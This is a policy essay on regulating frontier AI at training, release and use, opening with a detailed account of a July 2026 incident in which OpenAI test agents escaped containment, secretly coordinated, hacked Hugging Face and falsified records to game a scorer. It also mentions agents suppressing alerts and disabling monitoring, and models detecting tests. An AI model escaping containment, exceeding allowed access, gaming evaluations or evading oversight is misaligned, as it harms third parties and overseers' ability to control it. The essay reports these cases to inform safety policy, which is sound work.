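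An unreleased model can cause harm when a test goes wrong, when someone steals or leaks its weights, or when the developer uses it internally. The best-documented case, from July 2026, began with a test.

### The July 2026 incident

That month, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a secret text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to find out what the models could do without them.

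The following dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training runs, agents start leaving messages for one another |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym evaluation; on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it |
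| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint project with the safety group Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The internal model would therefore never have reached the release stage, which Sol had already passed. The trouble also started before training was over. In reinforcement learning, a model can cause damage while it is still learning because it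 carries out tasks on real computers.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

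The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR's slightly different explanation is that many agents had already obtained the secret text by cheating but expected the automatic scorer to notice, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, and the attack did not improve their scores. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some refused to join for this reason, but most of those on the board at the time took part.

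METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were also so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read much of them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

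OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 16 November, California sued the company, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those at issue. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

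Other laboratories have had similar problems. The news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Nobody knows the true number, because companies can mostly decide whether to disclose such incidents.

### Which rule could have prevented it

A release rule could not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI was not about to release either model. OpenAI runs ExploitGym to find out which safeguards a model will need when the public can use it, and a test with the filters on would not show how well the model can hack without them. Stricter release rules might even lead to more tests of this kind, because developers would have to give regulators more evidence about dangerous abilities in models that nobody yet understands well.

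A ban on large training runs probably would have prevented the harm. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, would almost certainly have prevented both models from being trained. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP might have allowed them. Under a licensing system, the outcome would have depended on the licence conditions, and the most useful conditions would have been about security.

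A security duty could also have applied without forbidding either model. A law could have required OpenAI to stop the evaluation after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The law would also have needed strict conditions for restarting, because the evaluations were interrupted in early July anyway, and when OpenAI resumed them with better defences, agents got past those within days.

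Monitoring might have made the bigger difference. OpenAI already had automated systems reading its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and its agreement with METR excluded the quality of the safeguards from the investigation. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could adopt that rule almost unchanged.

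A testing standard could have reduced the incentive to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. A standard could require developers to remove the impossible tasks they can identify, or to train agents to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But requiring these protections in every test would hide what the model might do for someone who had removed them. Some tests must run without them, so those tests need much better isolation.

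Some people who are otherwise wary of regulation support security rules. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes himself as cautious about new rules and would rather apply existing law, but he finds security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals. He would also have laboratories monitor their agents for unauthorised activity and report serious incidents involving internal models.

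### Stolen and leaked weights

The usual example of a leak is still Meta's LLaMA in 2023, which the Centre for Future Generations also uses. It is an imperfect example of theft from a laboratory, because the leak came from outside researchers to whom Meta had deliberately given the model. A stricter rule about who may receive a model before its public release might have prevented the leak, but better security at Meta would not have.

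There is little public evidence about more recent thefts, and the law does little to add to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This provision would not require a developer to tell the state that a foreign government had copied its best model if nobody had been hurt yet. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

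The July incident is some indirect evidence about security. Agents that were trying to pass a test gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and reached cloud passwords. The cluster supported virtual machines and may not have held any weights, but that access would have helped an intruder who was trying to steal them. Afterwards OpenAI said it was tightening control over access to its weights. Belfield's 2024 finding that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels may be out of date, but the July incident doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away.

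A stolen research model could be considerably more dangerous than a released model of the same ability. Much of what restrains a released model is outside its weights, in its instructions, its filters and the software that checks its actions. A thief would get none of these safeguards and could run the model under roughly the conditions of the July test.

### Internal use and the law

Developers that use a model internally give it real work and often access to systems that customers' copies could not reach. Boone reports that California's complaint mentions an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This worries people who expect laboratories to use each model to build the next, because a flaw in one model could affect its successors.

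California's legislators did write rules for this part of the pipeline. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but several of its duties for large developers apply whether or not they deploy a model:

- The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer reviews risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight.
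- The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

These duties are light. Developers write their own frameworks, and the law requires them to follow those frameworks but sets no minimum standard for isolating a dangerous model. The summaries are confidential. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could sincerely conclude that a test like the one in July posed no such risk.

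It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it did not, partly because the attack killed or injured nobody and partly because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The second reason is doubtful. Under one provision, an incident is reportable even without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to this provision, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym tests hacking, and OpenAI did not design it to make agents deceive the company.

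METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale. But as far as METR could tell, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and did not consider fooling people. A court would have to decide whether this behavior counts as deceiving the developer and whether it showed enough additional risk of catastrophe.

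Analysts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) mentions carve-outs for internal deployment, but also cites a legal analysis by Pistillo which finds that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail what the duties would involve once such a model is running. The Act supports both readings. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, which seems to describe the July evaluation. However, a company can put a system into service by using it itself in the EU, and under a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only in California would have a good argument that the Act did not apply.

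Lorica discusses two ways to tighten rules on internal use. One would require laboratories to evaluate a model before using it to develop its successor. He thinks this is practical in principle but doubts that a laboratory should judge its own model. The other would reverse the usual order by requiring three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research, on the theory that the public finds problems the developer missed. Lorica is not convinced, because ordinary users never give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems, so their experience may not reveal what it would do there.

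### Before release or before training

PauseAI could reasonably say that the July incident is what it had warned about. Although OpenAI had an isolated environment, monitoring systems and employees who noticed the problem twice, agents spent three days inside another company's network. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Security duties rely on the same kind of company that failed here. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so part of the problem came from training. The company paused training as part of its response.

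On the other hand, the failures were fairly ordinary. OpenAI had not switched on a monitor it already used elsewhere, and staff did not act on a warning they had correctly traced. A law could address both while restricting far less than a ban, which would also have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol and every later model of its size. The pause was also temporary. By late August, OpenAI was slowly resuming some of the work under new controls.

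The incident is good evidence that some harm occurs before release, so s, the share of harm that a release rule cannot prevent, is above zero. It does not show that s is large, since the damage was limited. It therefore supports rules that apply before release, but these could be security and testing requirements that let the training run go ahead. Supporting a ban on training also requires believing that containment will fall behind as models become more capable, and that a later failure could be much worse. The evidence on this is limited but not reassuring. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, another internal model exploited a mistake in a network's settings and gained limited access to the internet, and Lorica reports that the company paused some of its training again.

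## Release

Release rules apply once there is a finished model to test. American policy changed most at this stage in 2026. In early June President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing and ruled out using it as a basis for licences. By the end of the month his officials had made one company withdraw two models and were approving another company's first customers. By December, Congress had three serious bills that would give the government legal power to block models.

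### What a release rule has to settle

Legislators first have to choose who tests the model. The developer knows it best but loses money if the model fails the test. An auditor hired by the developer has a weaker conflict of interest, because it wants to be hired again. Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for income, and an intelligence agency may know attack methods that no private auditor knows, but governments struggle to recruit people who can keep up with the laboratories.

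The testers also need to know what to test for. They can measure a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, study the model's behavior, such as whether it lies about its own actions, or attack its safeguards to see how hard it is to get forbidden help. These tests can support different conclusions about whether the model is safe to release, since a model that hacks very well may still be safe to offer if its filters withstand attack. The rule therefore needs to define which combinations of results are acceptable and give someone the authority to apply that standard.

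If a model fails, the developer can add safeguards and try again, release it only to vetted customers, or not release it at all. The model still exists in all three cases, so someone could steal it or the developer could use it internally.

Governments can attach very different amounts of compulsion to the same tests. What separates the options is mainly what happens when officials reach no conclusion:

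| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | If officials reach no conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Publish or submit information about the model | The release goes ahead |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may offer early access | The developer decides |
| Power to block | Obey if the government objects | The release goes ahead |
| Licence | Wait for approval | The model stays unreleased |

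California's SB 53 is a notification rule at this stage. A developer must publish a report about a new frontier model before or when releasing it, but does not need the state's approval to release it.

The difference between a power to block and a licence depends on how often evaluators are unsure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 models a year come up for review and four of them are too dangerous to release. Evaluators reach the right verdict on three quarters of the dangerous models and three quarters of the harmless ones before the deadline, and no verdict on the rest. If the government only has a power to block, one dangerous model is released because nobody objected in time. A licence requirement would hold back that model, but also nine harmless ones. Someone who thinks a single dangerous release could be fatal will accept those nine delays. They may be too many if the risk is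 ordinary misuse, which the developer can often stop after release.

### The June order and what followed

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on 2 June, sets out a procedure for new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to be a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

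The 30 days were a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14.

The order omits much of what a release rule needs. Its threshold determines which models officials examine, but the order does not specify what result would make a model fail. The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses. The order also does not provide for testing whether a model pursues goals of its own, which is PauseAI's main worry. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that developers will see the results only "as appropriate", that officials have no deadline for responding, and that a developer has little means of challenging its model's classification.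 There are reasons for some of this secrecy, since the test tasks might teach attackers something and a developer that knew them could train its model for the test.

Events overtook the scheme within days. On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the department used export controls, as it does for chips. The government worried that there might be a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written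 reasons for the order.

Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to this at the government's request but did not want it to become "the long-term default". On the same day, 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding "company by company", without a law or a process.

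In July CNBC found that this had become a pattern. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration finished the framework for voluntary testing in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large companies had read it by then, but open-source developers had mostly been left out, as Stan (2026) described in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

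In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes sense if early access is meant to help repair American networks before attackers get the same tool, but less so if it is meant to show whether the model is safe, because a second team might notice something the first one missed.

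That month SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists its deadlines, the first of which is 31 December. By then each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

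American practice in December 2026 is therefore hard to place in the table above. No statute requires a developer to get approval, but every developer has seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product within days, so a White House request is probably hard to refuse. For developers, this can be as strict as a licence, but there is no published standard and they have no right to an answer.

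### Three bills

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compare the three main proposals. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. They differ in who tests and in whether a developer has to wait:

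| | Who tests | Is approval required before release? | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Government, voluntarily | No | Not under the order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | No, but models must meet government standards | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No | Yes |

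Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the only one of the three that would create a licence, and Hashim and his co-authors think it would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. That would still be a considerable change, because a statute can give developers a procedure to follow and challenge. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

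The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) described their November outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, which included civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft that followed goes further. Government evaluators would test a model before the company releases it and before the company uses it internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

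Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the three, although only MONITOR requires approval. Their judgement is reasonable because SAFE AI would cover models that stay inside the company, which a release licence does not. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Such limits would affect training and research. In PauseAI's terms, SAFE AI is at level 2 and partly at level 3.

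Its weakness is the timetable. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. At that pace, three more generations could appear before the tests became compulsory.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it has no binding federal safety standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described its first draft, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. By July the two had narrowed the override of state laws to three functions, and Trahan's latest version no longer overrides stricter state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of that version.

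According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July text, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The commentary calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", to which the sponsors added an emergency power.

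The power to block a model is hard to use without a standard. Under SAFE AI, an official could point to a requirement that the model had failed, while under FRONTIER the official would have to argue from the facts of the case that the model was dangerous, probably against a company that knew it much better. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute made a similar point in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition asked for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent evaluation before both internal use and release, and SAFE AI comes closest to providing these.

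Other drafts show that the subject is still unsettled. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would create a duty of care, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft was weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

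### Releases that a developer can take back

The June shutdown worked because Anthropic had kept the weights. The company could change who used the model, and for what, without retraining it. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older and weaker model answered when Fable users asked about certain dangerous subjects. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. When the government objected, Anthropic withdrew both versions, and two weeks later it restored one for a few users.

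By November the arrangement had stabilised. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as available to everyone, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The two are still the same model. A regulator of a hosted model therefore has many options between permitting and prohibiting it, and can later tighten or loosen the restrictions it chooses.

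OpenAI had no such options with gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had postponed the release for more tests because nobody can recall weights once they are published. For one test, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking, much as a well-funded attacker might. Even then, the model stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "high", and the company published the weights of the original models.

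Evaluators should assume that an open-weight model's safeguards will fail and test how dangerous the model is without them. Filters on a company's servers don't protect copies running elsewhere, and fine-tuning quickly removes most safeguards built into the model. Filtering the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, works better but does not stop every attack. Current safeguards for open-weight models make misuse harder but do not reliably prevent it. With a hosted model, it is reasonable to test the model and its filters together.

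Mistakes also do more harm with open weights. Suppose a release causes the same amount of harm every month and it takes two months to notice. A company that hosts the model can then end the harm by withdrawing it. If the weights are public and people keep using them for five years, the total harm is 30 times as large. The real ratio could be lower, because better models would replace this one and potential victims would improve their defences, or higher if misuse spread. Withdrawal also wouldn't help if a single catastrophe happened in the first two months. Still, the calculation suggests that a government could reasonably settle for the power to block hosted models but require a licence to publish the weights of the most capable ones.

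American proposals don't yet draw this line clearly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). A developer can do that with a model on its own servers, but not with copies on other people's computers. If the duty covered those copies, it would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of such models.

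A national release rule also has no force abroad. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American regulator cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its next one. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, made a related complaint about the withdrawal of Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risk that was not also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, the shutdown took a useful tool away from Anthropic's customers while doing very little to hinder attackers.

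### What the tests can miss

A test that finds no dangerous answers only sets an upper limit on how common they are. If evaluators try 10,000 requests and get no dangerous answers, the true rate p may still be above zero. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0003, so they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three requests in 10,000 would produce a dangerous answer. A service that handles ten million requests a day could then still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble what users will ask, and attackers break that assumption by looking for requests the testers didn't think of.

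Fable 5 is a recent example. Anthropic had tuned its safeguards so cautiously that they blocked harmless requests, but within days of the launch somebody found a possible way around them, though how serious it was is disputed.

GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates a different gap. When OpenAI announced the model on 26 June, it said Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and stayed below OpenAI's own risk threshold. But it warned that combining Sol with other tools could create unforeseen risks. About two weeks later, copies of Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in. They were a small minority of the agents and ran without their usual filters, so the attack does not prove that the assessment was wrong. But testing a single copy reveals little about what hundreds of copies can do when they share their findings.

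The attack in the same incident did not improve the agents' scores, so an evaluator who looked only at scores would have missed the most alarming thing the agents did.

Some models can also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, sometimes told testers that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its July 2026 safety policy. Running more tests does not help, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise many similar ones. Evaluators can try to make tests look more like real work or examine the model's internal activity, but neither method is reliable yet.

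Even perfect measurements would not settle how much danger is acceptable. Stamos judged Fable by comparison with what attackers could already get. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is freely available. As a permanent rule, however, it would let the permitted danger grow with each release. If every new model may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, the permitted danger after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1¹⁰). A fixed limit avoids this, but somebody has to set it, and neither the companies nor the government have agreed on a number. OpenAI applies its own threshold, the signatories of the White House accord will each write internal standards, and the NSA's benchmark is secret.

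### Examining a model that exists

Defenders of release rules can answer that, despite these faults, testers have an actual model to examine. They can try thousands of attacks, remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and measure what it does. When the government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable, they argued about a particular method of getting around particular safeguards, and outside experts could look at evidence and take a position. A dispute about a planned training run would have no such evidence to settle it.

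The case for regulating at release is strong for misuse. Testers can check whether a model can help an amateur attack a power grid, and if they get it wrong, the developer of a hosted model can tighten its filters the next day. Releasing the model in stages, first to network defenders and later to everyone, also gives potential victims time to fix the flaws it finds.

Regulation at release is weaker against the danger that PauseAI puts first. Tests reveal least about a model that conceals its aims during them, and the testers are exposed to that model before anybody has approved it. SAFE AI's requirement to test before internal use would move testing earlier, but some of the July agents got out during training, when there was no finished model to submit. How a release rule compares with a training rule here depends on how much a regulator can learn from a model that might be hiding something,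 which evaluators currently have no dependable way to measure.

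## Use

PauseAI ranks rules on use lowest because they depend on potentially millions of users obeying them. Its two examples are bans on autonomous programs such as AutoGPT and on dangerous instructions.

### Who has to obey

Both rules in these examples could apply to providers instead of users. In 2023 AutoGPT was a free program that people could run themselves, but by 2026 the big providers sold much the same function. In a September 2026 review of controls at inference, Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all let customers connect a model to outside tools and limit what it may do with them. A government that wanted to restrict autonomous agents on these services would have to regulate four companies. It could also require those companies to refuse dangerous instructions, which is much easier to enforce than a law against typing them.

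A law can also bind the businesses that apply a model, which the EU AI Act calls "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The Act therefore places duties on a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, but not on a customer who asks a chatbot about mortgages.

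Regulating hosts and businesses reduces the number of actors in the formula for violations, but it doesn't stop users from misusing AI. A host can obey the law and still miss a user who disguises a dangerous request. The rule's success therefore depends on how well hosts can detect the few users who mean harm, which is mostly a technical question.

This advantage disappears once people can download the weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home is both its host and its user, so nobody else sees the requests. According to Ansari, a monitor then has nothing to connect to, and the hardware is the only remaining place to intervene. Intervening there will not help much if the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so PauseAI's objection is right about these models.

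### Twenty controls at inference

Ansari rated 20 controls that could apply while a model is running. Monitoring records what happens, verification gives outsiders a reason to trust the records, and enforcement limits what the model or its user can do. Fifteen of the 20 have a technical basis in commercial production:

| Purpose | Controls | In production | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Count the computation behind each request; trace requests to an account |
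| Verification | 7 | 4 | Sign a model's calls to outside tools; show its written reasoning |
| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | Filter outputs; limit the number of requests; suspend a customer |

The other five include sealed computing environments that can prove which model is running. Providers could offer these within two or three years. Another is mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, but this still takes far too much computation for a frontier model.

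Ansari rated the controls without testing them, relying on technical documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by May 2026 and a briefer look at Amazon's. A control counts as "in production" if at least one major provider already runs the technology behind it. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 controls, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. This is decent agreement, but the sample is small.

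A control can be in use without being good enough for a regulator. Providers log which region handled a request, but the log doesn't prove where the chip was. They report how their models did in tests, but outsiders can't verify the results. Some providers show a model's written reasoning, although it may not be the reasoning that led to the answer.

Output filters also work differently at each company. Amazon sells one that customers configure, OpenAI offers a free one that customers must call separately, Google lets customers adjust the strictness in four categories, and Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers. Any of these might satisfy a law that simply required "output filtering".

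Ansari then asked whom each control would stop. The review distinguishes three levels of resources and four roles, including the user and the operator that runs the model. This is how many of the 20 controls Ansari rated adequate against these two:

| Who is trying to get around the controls | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

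The controls are fairly good against ordinary misuse, which companies built many of them to prevent. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines, because no provider's filters or logs apply there. Ansari rates 17 controls inadequate against such a state and three partly effective. One of those three is a limit on the number of requests. That rating seems generous, because a provider can't limit requests to a model running in the state's own data centre.

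Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but controls outside the model, such as separate filters, account limits and the power to suspend customers, can remain in place if the provider still runs the service.

Privacy is another limit. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unclear how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws allow. On the other hand, most countries have no frontier developers and few AI chips. For many of them, rules about how models are used inside their borders are the only effective rules available, although PauseAI ranks such rules low.

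### Harm that depends on the setting

Safety engineers usually judge a machine's safety in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose safety depends on the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. Work on frontier models mostly considers dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make bombs.

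Many everyday harms depend on how people use a model's output. An employer can use the same ranking of job applicants to decide whom to interview first or to reject half of them without reading their applications. A persuasive letter can advertise a real product or defraud people by selling one that doesn't exist. Medical advice is a mixed case. A wrong dose is wrong wherever the model is used, so testers can find some of the problem in the model, but the harm also depends on whether a doctor checks the answer.

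Rules on chips or training cannot address most of this. Suppose a bank trains a credit-scoring model with 1,000 parameters on ten million old loans, going through them 100 times. By the usual formula, training takes 6 × 10³ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹² FLOP, which is more than a trillion times below PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵. A laptop can do that in about a minute, so the bank could discriminate against thousands of people without using an AI chip. If it used a licensed frontier model instead, the licence would not determine which customers the bank turned away.

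A developer can't simply make the model fair in advance, either. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible. For example, if two groups repay their loans at different rates, a score generally cannot mean the same probability of repayment in both groups and also reject the same share of borrowers who would repay in each. Somebody has to choose one definition for lending and perhaps a different one for COMPAS, which American judges use to assess defendants' risk when sentencing them. Banning such programs would not remove bias, because the people who replaced them would have their own biases.

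Other harms depend much less on the setting. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them. A model that can break into thousands of networks on its own, or one that resists being shut down, is dangerous almost wherever it runs. In these cases it can make sense to keep the ability from existing, which only an upstream rule can do.

### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and harmful manipulation or deception. Uses on a longer *high-risk* list are legal but carry duties. They include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit, and performing safety functions in robot-assisted surgery.

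The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a business that uses a high-risk system to follow the system's instructions, have competent people oversee it, monitor how it works and keep logs for at least six months. The business must also tell people when AI helps make decisions about them, and an employer must also notify the affected workers. A chip maker could do none of this, and even the model's developer often couldn't, because it may not know that a customer is using the model to choose whom to hire.

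Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. That was six days before the original deadline for many high-risk uses. The current dates are:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
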